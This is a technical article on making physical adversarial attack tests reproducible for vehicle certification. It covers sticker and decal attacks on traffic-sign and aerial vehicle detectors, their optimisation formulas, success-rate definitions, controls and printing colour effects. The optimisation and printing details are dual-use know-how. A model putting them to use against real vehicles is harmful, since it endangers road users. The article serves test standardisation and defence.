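# Reproducibility of physical adversarial attack tests for vehicle certification

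## From a digital pattern to a test result

A physical adversarial attack alters a real object or scene, before a camera records it, to make a perception model err. In a vehicle, the perception model is the software, usually a neural network, that turns camera images into labels such as "stop sign" or "pedestrian". Many physical attacks use a printed pattern, such as a poster over the whole face of a sign or a few stickers on it. In a digital attack, the attacker edits the pixels after capture and so controls exactly what the model receives. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) reviews 94 attacks and attributes the difficulty of physical attacks to lighting, distance and the limits of cameras, which weaken a pattern before it reaches the model. It also calls for standardised benchmarks and evaluation criteria.

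*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017; final version 2018) covers every step from digital pattern to test result except the last, the response of a vehicle. The team wanted a classifier to label a real American stop sign as a Speed Limit 45 sign. They built the classifier themselves, a small neural network called LISA-CNN that was trained on 17 common American signs and labelled 91 per cent of its test images correctly. They had full access to its internal weights, which the optimisation requires.

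### Computing the pattern

The computer starts from a photograph of the sign and changes the colours in small steps, each chosen to raise the model's score for the wrong label. A pattern fitted to a single photograph tends to fail when the camera moves or the light changes. Attackers commonly use two methods to prepare the pattern for real-world conditions.

Expectation over transformation averages the attack's objective over many simulated views. At every step the computer draws a batch of random changes (a rotation, a shift in brightness, some camera noise), applies them to the current pattern, and adjusts the pattern so that the average score for the wrong label rises. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wrote the objective as

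maximise over x′: E [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ], with t drawn from T

In this formula, x is the original image or surface, x′ the altered one, y the label the attacker wants, and t one random change from the chosen range T. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the altered object looking like the original. For 3D-printed objects, the team let overall brightness vary by a factor of 0.5 to 2.0. They also let each colour channel vary by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3, partly to allow for printing error. They then took 100 photographs of each object. The model labelled a printed turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, "turtle" in 2 and something else in 16. It labelled a baseball designed to pass as an espresso "espresso" in 59, "baseball" in 10 and something else in 31.

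Two laboratories that both use expectation over transformation will make different patterns if they choose different ranges for T. Athalye and colleagues give no guarantee for views outside the chosen range, and a wider range generally needs a more visible pattern. Results also vary within a single range. Across 200 simulated objects, the mean success rate was 83.4 per cent with a standard deviation of 21.7 points, so the result for a single pattern is weak evidence about the method that produced it.

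The non-printability score deals with colour. Sharif and colleagues introduced it in 2016 for eyeglass frames that fool face recognition, and Eykholt and colleagues restate it as

NPS = Σ (over colours p̂ in the pattern) Π (over colours p′ in the palette) |p̂ − p′|

The palette is a list of colours that the printer can produce. For each colour in the pattern, the formula multiplies the distances to all the palette colours, then adds up the products. A colour that exactly matches a palette entry contributes zero. With a palette of only black and white, and each channel running from 0 to 1, mid-grey scores 0.75 and a near-black at 0.1 on every channel scores 0.27. Adding mid-grey to the palette lowers the near-black's score to about 0.19, although its nearest printable colour is still black, at the same distance. Scores from laboratories with different palettes are therefore not comparable,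 and a low score does not measure the print itself.

Eykholt and colleagues combined both ideas, with one change. They feared that purely synthetic transformations would miss subtle physical effects, so they averaged over real photographs of signs at various distances, angles and lighting as well as over simulated changes. Their objective was

minimise over δ: λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E [ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*) ]

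where δ is the pattern, M a mask that confines it to chosen patches of the sign, xᵢ one of the images, Tᵢ the function that tilts and scales the pattern along with the sign, and J the model's error relative to the wanted label y*. Much of this rests on local choices. The team placed the mask by looking at a first, unconstrained solution and picking out the vulnerable regions, and they give the optimiser's step size only as a range from 0.0001 to 1. Somebody who follows the description faithfully can still arrive at a different sticker.

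### From the printer to the vehicle

**Printing.** The printer turns the digital pattern into an attack artefact, the manufactured object that carries the attack. Every combination of printer, ink and material has its own gamut, the set of colours it can produce, and colours outside it shift. Prints from the same machine can also differ. Athalye and colleagues found that colour accuracy varied between prints from the commercial 3D-printing process they used.

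Someone then cuts out the stickers and mounts them on the sign. Position, rotation, trapped air and the sign's own surface can all differ between laboratories. One of the 2018 designs, stickers that imitate graffiti, did worse than the others, and Eykholt and colleagues suspected "region mismatches" as the cause. This most likely means that the stickers did not cover exactly the regions used in the optimisation.

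**Lighting.** Illuminance is the light falling on the sign, measured in lux, and luminance is the light leaving it towards the camera, measured in candelas per square metre. Two laboratories can use the same illuminance and get different luminance, because gloss and the angle of the lamp change how much light the sign returns to the camera. The 2018 team did not control ambient light, which ranged from indoor to outdoor conditions.

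Lens, sensor, exposure, distance, angle and motion all affect how the camera captures the pattern. The stationary tests used 15 positions, from 5 to 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres) and up to 60 degrees off axis. The graffiti stickers produced the intended label at 10 of them, which gives the published 66.67 per cent. They worked at one of the five positions at 5 feet and at nine of the ten further out. A laboratory that left out the closest positions would have reported 90 per cent for the same stickers and sign.

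**Image processing.** The image signal processor (ISP) turns raw sensor values into a picture by adjusting colour, contrast and noise. Software then crops the picture to the sign. In the 2018 work, a person did the cropping so that each picture matched the clean images used to make the pattern. An abstract-art sticker design succeeded at all 15 positions against LISA-CNN. A similar design succeeded at 80 per cent of those positions against a second network, trained on German signs with American stop signs substituted. With a pseudo-random crop that still contained most of the sign, the average success rates fell to 70 and 60 per cent.

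The model returns labels with confidence values, and a small difference in the picture can change which label comes first. With the abstract-art sticker at 5 feet and 45 degrees, the model gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. This counts as a full success, but a slightly duller print might have made it a failure. Laboratories may also run different versions of the model, and some may count any wrong label as a success while others count only the intended one.

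**Vehicle response.** A vehicle's software tracks a sign over time rather than acting on a single frame, and may compare the sign with a map before the vehicle brakes or drives on. An attack succeeds at the system level only if it changes what the vehicle finally displays or does. Eykholt and colleagues approximated this by filming signs with a smartphone on a moving car, from about 250 feet (76 metres) away and at up to 20 miles an hour. They classified every tenth frame, and LISA-CNN gave the attack's target label for 84.8 per cent of those showing the abstract-art sticker. They assumed that a real vehicle would take a majority vote over frames, but no vehicle in the experiment acted on the labels. They measured the error rate of their own classifiers on cropped pictures, and how far it carries over to cars on the road is disputed.

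### Repeatability, reproducibility and replication

Repeatability is agreement between results when the same laboratory repeats the same test with the same artefact and equipment within a short time. For example, a technician might photograph a stickered sign at 15 positions in the morning, repeat the test after lunch, and compare the two success rates. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) publishes the International Vocabulary of Metrology, the reference dictionary of measurement science. JCGM, in *[VIM3] 2.20 repeatability condition of measurement*, requires the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location to stay the same.

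Reproducibility is agreement between results when different laboratories, operators and equipment follow the same protocol. For example, the technician ships the stickered sign to a second laboratory, which photographs it with its own camera and lamps. JCGM also allows the measuring systems to use different procedures, but it adds that a specification should state which conditions changed and which did not. Stating this is essential for attack tests because sending the same print to a second laboratory tests the effect of different lamps and cameras, while sending only the print file also tests the effect of a different printer.

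Replication is a new attempt to reproduce a published result from its description or code, including remaking the attack pattern. For example, a third group would read the 2018 paper, train its own network, compute its own stickers and test them on its own sign. If the attack failed, the cause could be anything from the optimiser to the camera.

In ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, the first part of the standard ISO 5725, repeatability and reproducibility are the two extremes of precision, with the least and the most variation between results. The basic model behind the standard splits a single result into three parts:

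y = m + B + e

A test result is the sum m + B + e, where m is the general mean, B is the bias of one laboratory, and e is the random error of one run. The reproducibility standard deviation σ_R is given by σ_R² = σ_L² + σ_r², where σ_L is the standard deviation of B and σ_r that of e. If repeat runs of an attack test scatter by 3 percentage points and laboratories differ by 8, σ_R is about 8.5 points. A laboratory that averages a hundred runs reduces its random error from 3 points to about 0.3, but its bias remains because it uses the same printer, lamps and camera every time.

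Machine-learning researchers use the words differently, and inconsistently. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) found the three terms used interchangeably in earlier papers. It uses "reproducibility" only for cases where a different team obtains the results with the original authors' code and data. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) collects definitions from several fields, some of which contradict each other. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results have been confirmed, originally took "repeatability" and "reproducibility" from the metrology vocabulary. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains that it swapped "reproducibility" and "replication" in 2020. Under ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, a result is now reproducible if an independent group obtains it with the author's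 artifacts, which are digital objects such as scripts or datasets.

A paper on sticker attacks can be called "reproducible" when a second team runs the original code on the original photographs, without printing anything. For a test laboratory, this check covers the model output but not printing, mounting, lighting or image capture.

### What a certification test needs

Eykholt and colleagues ran the 2018 experiment to demonstrate that stickers can make a sign classifier fail across many distances and angles. A success is enough to support that claim, and a failed attempt elsewhere does not refute it, so the researchers could choose the model, sign, crop and sticker design. This approach is largely sound as research. They noted that no standard evaluation method existed and proposed one in which a photograph counts only if the model correctly labels the clean sign from the same distance and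 angle.

Certification reverses the usual incentive to make an attack succeed, because the vehicle passes when the attack fails. An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the vehicle, such as a faded print, a crooked sticker, or lighting outside the range the pattern was optimised for. A careless laboratory would therefore pass more vehicles than a careful one. The laboratory has to show that its artefact could have worked before it credits the vehicle with resisting the attack.

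It also needs a fixed protocol that defines the measurand, the exact quantity the test is meant to measure, and the conditions under which that quantity holds. "Success rate of a sticker attack on a stop sign" is too incomplete to serve as a measurand. The definition also has to specify the positions, the light, the print tolerances, how the system selects the image region, the interval between frames and which error counts. The 2018 team left several of these open or settled them by hand.

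The result also needs a stated uncertainty. ISO points out that a difference between a test result and a specified value may lie within unavoidable random error, in which case the test has not established a real deviation. Suppose a regulation allowed an attack success rate of up to 10 per cent. With the 8.5 points from the earlier example, one laboratory could measure 6 per cent and another 14 per cent on identical vehicles, and neither result would show whether the vehicles met the limit. ISO's *Guidance for the use of repeatability, reproducibility and trueness estimates* (2017) covers how to use precision figures to evaluate this uncertainty.

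Any competent laboratory should reach the same verdict on a vehicle, whatever the law eventually requires of it. The established way to check this is a collaborative study, in which several laboratories apply one method to nominally identical items. ISO 5725 fits attack tests imperfectly because it covers only methods that yield a single value on a continuous scale, and a single sticker trial either succeeds or fails. ISO's *Statistical analysis for evaluating the precision of binary measurement methods* (2021) offers five methods for analysing yes-or-no results from such studies. It also requires nominally identical samples, which for stickers depends first on the printer.

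## What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate becomes a measurand only when a laboratory has fixed what makes one trial, what makes a success and which trials enter the total. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, give enough detail to show how much depends on those choices. They printed full-size stop signs with stickers from several published methods. One was the method of Eykholt and colleagues, adapted to hide the sign from an object detector, a model that finds objects in a picture as well as naming them. The team filmed each sign with a phone along a car's line of approach, from 45 metres away to 4. They divided the approach into nine ranges and ran at least 400 frames from each through the detectors. For the Eykholt stickers and a detector called YOLO v2, the results were:

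| Distance to sign | Clean sign detected | Stickered sign detected | Missed, so counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 65.4% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 25–45 m (four ranges) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The published success rate of 71.2 per cent is the unweighted average across nine distance ranges. YOLO v2 never detected the clean sign beyond 20 metres, so in more than half of the ranges, a failure to detect the stickered sign counts as a success even though the detector also missed the clean one. Counted the same way, a sign without stickers has a success rate of 66.4 per cent, which leaves about 5 points for the stickers. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the stickered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

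The average attack success rate up to 20 metres is 35.3 per cent. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists the same figures for the first six ranges, but averages up to 30 metres and gives 56.8 per cent.

The 2023 team also fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software. They counted the runs in which the car crossed the stop line, and found none in ten runs at each of three speeds, from 25 to 35 miles an hour.

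### Frames, segments, drives and responses

A frame count gives every picture equal weight, so the result depends on where the pictures were taken. Averaging by distance segment reduces that dependence but requires choosing how to weight the segments. In the table above, the one-metre range nearest the sign counts as much as each five-metre range. Weighting by length would raise the average from 71.2 to 74.1 per cent.

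Neither average shows whether the misses came at a distance that mattered. Tracking software keeps track of an object through frames in which the detector misses it, so scattered misses may have no effect on driving. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on driving software, cites an estimate that an attack could succeed in up to 98 per cent of frames and still not disturb tracking. In the 2023 simulation, a car at 30 miles an hour needed about 15 metres to brake. With a different sticker design, the detector YOLO v3 still found the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker had the sign before the car had to brake.

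When a test counts drive-pasts, each approach is one trial, however many frames it contains. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports tests of this kind using fake signs and production cars, with ten drives per scenario. A drive counted as a success if the fake sign appeared on the car's display, and the overall success rate was 97 per cent. Ten drives can only give a multiple of 10 per cent, so this figure pools scenarios whose separate rates may differ. Between drives, the testers moved the car away and made sure that its memory of the sign had cleared. Otherwise, one success could carry over into the next trial.

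A count of vehicle responses needs its own definition of failure. In their tests on production cars, Wang and colleagues counted a hiding attack as successful if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed to react to it. The 2023 simulation counted stop-line crossings. Both are system-level measures, but failing to display a sign and running a stop sign are different events, so their rates are not interchangeable.

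Pictures with several objects raise a similar problem. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) counts a picture as a success if the attack hides any one object in it. If each picture shows five pedestrians and the attack hides one in each, the success rate is 100 per cent by picture and 20 per cent by pedestrian. Counting by picture makes sense for safety, since one unseen pedestrian is enough for a collision, but the resulting rate rises with the number of people in the scene.

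The attack success rate also depends on the detection threshold, which is the confidence score below which the tester counts an object as hidden. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) sets the threshold at 0.25. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) sets it at 0.50. In several of the successful attacks it illustrates, the model still detected the vehicle with a confidence between 0.42 and 0.49, so those attacks would count as failures at a threshold of 0.25.

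### What goes in the denominator

Suppose a model recognises a clean sign in 80 of 100 frames. With the attack in place, it fails in 60 of those 80 frames and in the 20 it already missed. Counting all 80 errors gives an attack success rate of 80 per cent. Counting only the 60 errors that the attack introduced gives 60 per cent when divided by all 100 frames, or 75 per cent when divided by the 80 frames in which the model recognised the clean sign. Only the 75 per cent figure measures how often the attack makes the model fail where it had worked before.

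Published studies use different denominators for attack success rate. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) counts a success only if the model was correct without the attack, but divides by every frame, so its rate cannot exceed the model's clean accuracy. *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) divides by the objects that the detector found without the attack. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* divides by every frame for hiding attacks and by correctly detected frames for attacks that change a sign's label.

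*DARTS* (2018) calculates its drive-by success rate using only the frames in which the system detected a sign during the attack. If the system detected an attack sign in only 10 of 100 frames and misread it as the attacker intended in 9 of those, the success rate would be 90 per cent.

Shrestha and colleagues give the clearest rule. They studied decals on vehicle roofs, designed to make models that analyse drone images miss the vehicle, and tested them mainly in simulated images. An instance is "attackable" if the model locates the vehicle in the clean picture. For a detector this means a confidence of at least 0.50 and a predicted box that matches the true one, with the area the two boxes share at least half of the area they cover together. Then

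ASR = (1/|A|) · Σ (over i in A) 1[model fails on instance i under attack]

where ASR is the attack success rate, A the set of attackable instances, |A| their number, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If A is empty, the rate is undefined. Reporting zero would be a serious error in certification, because a camera system that missed every clean sign would earn a perfect score for resisting attacks.

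This happened with one model in the study, which searches for whatever a text prompt describes. Given "a vehicle seen from above", it located no vehicle well enough to count, so the team called the rate undefined. They did the same for a set of real photographs in which only 5 of 24 clean pictures passed the check, although their formula would have allowed a rate out of five. A test protocol would be better if it set a minimum size for A in advance.

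Even a well-defined attack success rate can cover only a small part of the test set. DeepLabv3-R101, a segmentation model, which marks the pixels belonging to a vehicle, located only 678 of 2,534 vehicle instances in clean images. The attack success rate against it therefore describes about a quarter of the instances, probably the easier ones. Two vehicles that are each tested on their own attackable frames are tested on different images, so a report should give the size of A with the rate.

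Fake signs need a different check, because there is no original sign to recognise. The tester has to confirm that the model reports no such sign at that spot when the fake is absent. *APRICOT* (2019), a collection of photographs of printed patches, counts a false detection only if it overlaps the patch. This rule excludes errors elsewhere in the picture, but a correct detection of a bench also overlaps a patch lying on it.

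### Controls and net attack success

A clean comparison leaves one explanation open. Any sticker covers part of a sign, and any decal changes the look of a roof, so a model may fail because something is there and not because of the optimised pattern. A control artefact, with the same size, place and material but no optimised pattern, measures that effect. Shrestha and colleagues ran the digital equivalent, placing the unoptimised design that the attack started from on the same vehicles at the same size, and calculated

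net = ASR(attack) − ASR(control)

Their results for one decal design include these:

| Model | Task | Attack | Control | Net | Control as share of attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | detection | 0.053 | 0.034 | +0.019 | 64% |
| FCOS | detection | 0.068 | 0.049 | +0.019 | 72% |
| YOLOv8n | detection | 0.063 | 0.037 | +0.026 | 59% |
| Faster R-CNN | detection | 0.032 | 0.011 | +0.021 | 34% |
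| DeepLabv3-R101 | segmentation | 0.667 | 0.173 | +0.494 | 26% |

RetinaNet lost 5.3 per cent of its attackable vehicles under the attack decal and 3.4 per cent under the harmless one, so nearly two thirds of the apparent success did not depend on the attack pattern. With a second decal, limited to colours the team's printer could reproduce, FCOS had a raw rate of 5.3 per cent against the same control rate of 4.9 per cent. The study gives the control's share of the raw rate as between one half and nine tenths for detectors, but the share for Faster R-CNN is well below that range.

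Subtracting the control's success rate sometimes changes the result very little. In *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022), a printed patch on toy cars succeeded 95.9 per cent of the time, while a random-pixel patch of the same size and shape succeeded 3.7 per cent of the time. The net rate of 92.2 percentage points leaves little doubt that the pattern caused the errors.

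The effect of a control also varies by model, so a control result from one model cannot serve for another. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, scored person detectors by average precision, which combines missed and false detections, with clean pictures set at 100. In their digital tests, a control patch of random noise lowered the score to 94.5 for Faster R-CNN and 77.7 for DETR. An established attack patch lowered DETR's score to 51.2, a drop only about twice as large as the one from noise alone.

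There is also no single neutral control. Against the segmentation model SegFormer-B0, the printable decal of Shrestha and colleagues had a success rate of 0.127, compared with 0.001 for their unoptimised decal and 0.082 for a plain grey square of the same size. Subtracting the control's rate gives a net rate of 0.126 with the unoptimised decal and 0.045 with the grey square. Part of the reason for this difference may be that an unoptimised decal can help the model. On a box truck with a featureless roof, it improved the match between predicted and true vehicle outlines in 98 per cent of instances, and by more on average than the grey square did. A control that helps the model makes the attack look stronger.

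Some studies use a ratio instead. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) divides a car's average detection score with the patch by its average score in patch-free footage of the same scene. A similar ratio for the detection rates in the stop-sign table is 0.86, meaning that the stickers removed about 14 per cent of detections. This kind of ratio allows for objects that were already hard to detect, but a control artefact is still needed to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the object.

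### Systems that remember a sign

Some production cars keep a sign in memory after the camera has lost it. In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested four recent models by showing each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hiding it for 20 to 60 seconds and then driving past the spot. Three cars behaved every time as if the sign were still there, and the fourth never did. Ordinary object tracking typically holds an object for three seconds at most, but these three cars kept the sign until they had passed its position.

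This memory makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to fool the car with a fake one. An attack that hides a sign has to work at every moment when the car could otherwise detect and store it, whereas the car has to detect and store a fake sign only once.

The team turned this into two formulas. Let d be the distance over which the system normally detects the sign, v the car's speed and t the shortest time the sign must be in view for the system to store it. The car travels v·t metres in that time, so the approach contains m = d/(vt) chances to store the sign. If the attack succeeds at chance j with probability f_j, and the chances are independent, an attack that hides the sign succeeds overall with probability f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m. A fake sign fails only if it fails at every chance, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f₁) × … × (1 − f_m).

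Tests usually measure success over n wider distance segments. Each covers m/n chances, which gives

SysHA = Π (over i = 1 … n) f_i^(d/(nvt))

SysAA = 1 − Π (over i = 1 … n) (1 − f_i)^(d/(nvt))

for hiding and appearing attacks respectively. Take ten segments with one chance in each. A hiding attack that works 90 per cent of the time in every segment succeeds overall with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. A fake sign that works only 10 per cent of the time in every segment succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The attack with the far worse segment rate is nearly twice as likely to affect what the car displays.

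The team's measurements show the same reversal. For one published method, the average frame-level success rate was 87.1 per cent for hiding a stop sign and roughly a third of that for making one appear. The system-level formulas gave 45.1 per cent for hiding a sign and 87.6 per cent for making one appear. The success rate of the Eykholt stickers fell from 56.8 per cent at frame level to 6.6 per cent at system level.

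SysHA has a practical advantage over the average, which rises when testers add distances at which no detector could find the sign. Those distances leave SysHA unchanged because each one multiplies the product by one. SysHA also correctly gives a score of zero to a clean sign that the detector always finds at close range.

Its weakness is that nobody outside the manufacturer knows t. The team averaged their results over values from 0.05 seconds, one frame of a typical camera, to one second, the shortest viewing time they tried on the cars. If a hiding attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time throughout a 30-metre approach at 25 miles an hour, SysHA is about 75 per cent for t = 1 second, 32 per cent for a quarter of a second and 0.3 per cent for 0.05 seconds. At 5 miles an hour, the speed of the team's car trials, the one-second figure drops to 24 per cent because the car has more chances to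 detect the sign.

The formulas also leave out stickers that cause one sign to be read as another. For those, the result depends on whether a later reading replaces the stored one. If it does, the speed limit displayed depends on the last readings before the vehicle reaches the sign; otherwise, it depends on the first reading.

### Testing the independence assumption

Multiplying the segment rates assumes that success in one segment does not change the odds in the next. This is doubtful because the print, the weather and the camera stay the same throughout a drive. Suppose an attack works in every segment on nine days out of ten and in none on the tenth. Each segment rate is then 90 per cent, and so is the true hiding rate, but multiplying the rates for ten segments gives 35 per cent.

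The attack could instead fail in exactly one of the ten segments on each drive, with each segment failing equally often. Every segment rate would still be 90 per cent, but the sign would never be hidden for a whole drive. Segment rates of 90 per cent therefore allow any hiding rate from 0 to 90 per cent. If a fake-sign attack succeeds 10 per cent of the time in each segment, the share of drives in which it succeeds at least once can be anywhere from 10 to 100 per cent.

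The car trials give only indirect evidence about whether successes in different segments are independent. Wang and colleagues drove each of 30 combinations of car, sign type and sticker three times, and every combination either failed all three times or succeeded all three times. The 28 failures are consistent with independence, because multiplying moderate success rates gives a result close to zero. The two successes are harder to explain with moderate rates, because a hiding attack with a 35 per cent chance per drive would succeed three times in a row only about 4 per cent of the time. Either those stickers worked almost perfectly in every segment or their successes tended to occur together, and the display could not show which. All the drives also took place in similar afternoon light, so lighting, a likely common cause, barely varied.

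The 2023 simulation also treated missed detections as independent, by deleting detections at random. A tracker can bridge scattered misses more easily than the same number in a row, so the stickers may have a greater effect than the simulation's lack of stop-line crossings suggests.

A laboratory with access to the model's output can test the independence assumption directly. It records the result for every segment of every drive, then compares the share of drives in which the attack succeeded in all segments with the product of the segment success rates. With ten segments at 90 per cent, independence predicts about 35 complete successes in 100 drives. A count of 70 would rule out independence for practical purposes, and the laboratory should then report the count instead of the product.

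### What a report must state

For two laboratories to compare their success rates, each report has to give:

- the unit of one trial (frame, distance segment, drive-past or vehicle response), and how the laboratory combined results across objects, runs, scenarios and models;
- the error that counts as a success, with the confidence threshold and any overlap rule;
- the distances, angles and speeds covered, the interval between frames and the weight given to each segment;
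- the check without the attack, the number of trials that passed it and the total number attempted, with "undefined" where too few passed;
- the attack rate and the control rate separately as well as the net rate, with a description of the control artefact;
- for tests on a whole vehicle, the display or action observed, the moment of observation and how the testers cleared the vehicle's memory between drives;
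- for SysHA or SysAA, the values of d, v and t, the individual segment rates and any evidence for independence.

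## Printing, inks and materials

Two laboratories that count successes the same way can still get different results because they tested different objects made from the same file. The printer, the inks and the material all change the colours the optimiser produced, and some of these changes continue for as long as the object is in use.

### How a requested colour becomes a printed one

The optimiser stores each colour as three numbers, for red, green and blue light. A printer uses dots of cyan, magenta, yellow and black ink, and the material underneath reflects whatever light the inks do not absorb. The gamut, or range of printable colours, therefore depends on the material as well as the printer, and a new roll of vinyl can change it. Strong greens and blues that a screen shows easily are often outside the gamut.

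A device profile is a file that links ink amounts to the colours they produce on one material. Making one requires printing a chart of colour patches and measuring each patch. Colour-management software then uses the profile in reverse to find the ink amounts for each requested colour.

The rendering intent setting controls how software handles colours the printer cannot produce. Under the relative colorimetric intent, the software keeps printable colours, apart from an adjustment for the white of the material, and moves each unprintable colour to the edge of the printer's colour range, or gamut. Two different greens in a pattern can therefore print as the same green. The perceptual intent compresses the whole range of colours, which preserves more of the differences between them but shifts colours that the printer could have matched. If a laboratory sends only the file, the rendering intent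 depends on the other laboratory's printer driver.

Dry Creek Photo, a printer-profiling service, attributes a printer's output range mainly to the paper surface, because matt paper scatters some light towards the viewer at every angle, which makes its darkest black lighter. Glossy material gives a deeper black from most angles, but at the mirror angle it produces a white glare that hides the pattern.

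Colours keep changing after printing. Water-based inks shift colour as they dry, and the solvent inks common on vinyl give off solvent for a day or more. Sunlight and rain then fade the print, usually one ink faster than the others, so the hue changes as well as the colour strength.

### What a ΔE00 value means

CIEDE2000 starts from measured colours in CIELAB, a colour space with one axis for lightness and two for hue and strength of colour. The strength is called chroma. With its optional weighting factors set to 1, the formula is

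ΔE00 = √[ (ΔL′/S_L)² + (ΔC′/S_C)² + (ΔH′/S_H)² + R_T · (ΔC′/S_C) · (ΔH′/S_H) ]

where ΔL′, ΔC′ and ΔH′ are the differences in lightness, chroma and hue, the S terms scale each one to human sensitivity, and R_T is a correction for blues. A value of 1 is roughly the smallest difference that a careful observer sees between two patches side by side. Most people notice a difference of 5 at once.

If a printer misses the chroma of a yellow by 10 units, the resulting ΔE00 is 6.9 when the yellow is pale (chroma around 10) and 2.7 when it is strong (chroma around 60). Human eyes are less sensitive to such errors in strong colours, but there is no reason to expect the same of a neural network, and many attack patterns use strong colours. Equal ΔE00 values can therefore correspond to quite different changes in the model's input.

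### Why the non-printability score does not describe a printer

The non-printability score is meant to keep a pattern within the gamut, and researchers still use it much as they did in 2016. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) gave it a fixed weight of 0.01 when designing patches for cars seen from above. *DOEPatch* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2023) added it to the objective for printed T-shirts.

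The formula itself varies. Eykholt and colleagues multiply the distances to every palette colour, whereas the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) gives a version that uses only the nearest one:

NPS = Σ (over colours p̂ in the pattern) min (over colours p′ in the palette) |p̂ − p′|²

With a black and white palette, the near-black from the earlier example scores 0.03 by this formula and 0.27 by the other. This formula is an improvement because adding mid-grey to the palette no longer changes the near-black's score. But two papers that report a non-printability score may be reporting different quantities.

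Both versions depend on where the palette came from. The survey describes it as a library of printable colours taken from the physical world, so the list may well be accurate for some printer. Shrestha and colleagues object that researchers then treat such a list as a fixed reference instead of measuring the printer they use. A score of zero shows that the pattern contains only colours on the list, not that a different inkjet can reproduce them on a particular vinyl. Software calculates the score before printing, so it cannot reflect a blocked nozzle or the wrong profile.

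*Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) tested printed patches meant to make a detector report a stop sign. The detector's confidence stayed below the threshold of 0.5, which the paper attributes to the restricted range of colours. That explanation is plausible for those patches but doubtful as a general rule, because a measured palette has since made some attacks stronger.

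### The measured-gamut experiment

Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours on the printer and material they intended to use, scanned it, and straightened the scan using four square markers at the corners. The median ΔE00 between specified and reproduced colours was 14.4, and one patch in twenty was off by more than 24.9. Mean chroma fell from 60.1 to 32.7, a loss of about 46 per cent. These figures compare a print with its source file. A laboratory replacing a worn sticker needs to know how much two prints of the same file differ, which these figures do not measure.

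The team then optimised two roof decals with the same 17 recorded settings and different ink sets. One decal could use colours from an evenly spaced RGB cube, the usual stand-in for a printer's palette. The other could use only colours that the chart had shown to be printable. In the cube decal, the median distance from a colour to the nearest printable one was 8.0, and in the other it was zero. The team ran each optimisation from three random starting points, or seeds, and scored all six decals on the same 2,534 simulated vehicle views. Some of the attack success rates were:

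| Model | Cube colours, mean (range) | Printable colours, mean (range) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 (segmentation) | 0.655 (0.647–0.667) | 0.775 (0.768–0.785) | +0.120 |
| SegFormer-B0 (segmentation) | 0.106 (0.098–0.118) | 0.147 (0.127–0.172) | +0.041 |
| FCN-R50 (segmentation) | 0.187 (0.180–0.195) | 0.213 (0.193–0.228) | +0.025 |
| UPerNet-Swin-T (segmentation) | 0.037 (0.034–0.042) | 0.035 (0.030–0.039) | −0.003 |
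| CLIPSeg, prompt "a car" | 0.553 (0.545–0.562) | 0.434 (0.424–0.444) | −0.120 |
| FCOS (detection) | 0.066 (0.065–0.068) | 0.056 (0.053–0.061) | −0.010 |
| YOLOv8n (detection) | 0.062 (0.062–0.063) | 0.044 (0.041–0.049) | −0.018 |

Both decals have the same control, so any difference in raw success is also a difference in net success. Printable colours helped the attack on DeepLabv3-R101 and hurt it by the same amount on CLIPSeg, a segmentation model that takes its target from a text prompt.

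Repeating the test with different random seeds changed the conclusion. In the first run, the printable decal did better on all six conventional segmentation models. After three runs, the ranges were separate on only three of them, and on UPerNet-Swin-T the order reversed, though by less than the normal variation between runs. With three runs per decal, an exact permutation test cannot give a p-value below 0.10, so even a result with separate ranges is only modest evidence on its own. The cube decal's higher rates are also for a decal that this printer could not make, because the simulation kept its unprintable colours.

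One possible explanation was that a printable palette has fewer and duller colours, which would keep the optimiser from using fine detail that a distant camera cannot see. The team tested this on SegFormer-B0 with eleven more patches, including a new run of the measured palette, which scored 0.151. Raising that palette's chroma by half gave 0.146 and doubling it gave 0.142, both within normal variation, while halving it gave 0.103. Palettes of 3, 5, 16 and 32 colours scored 0.110, 0.119, 0.107 and 0.126, with no trend.

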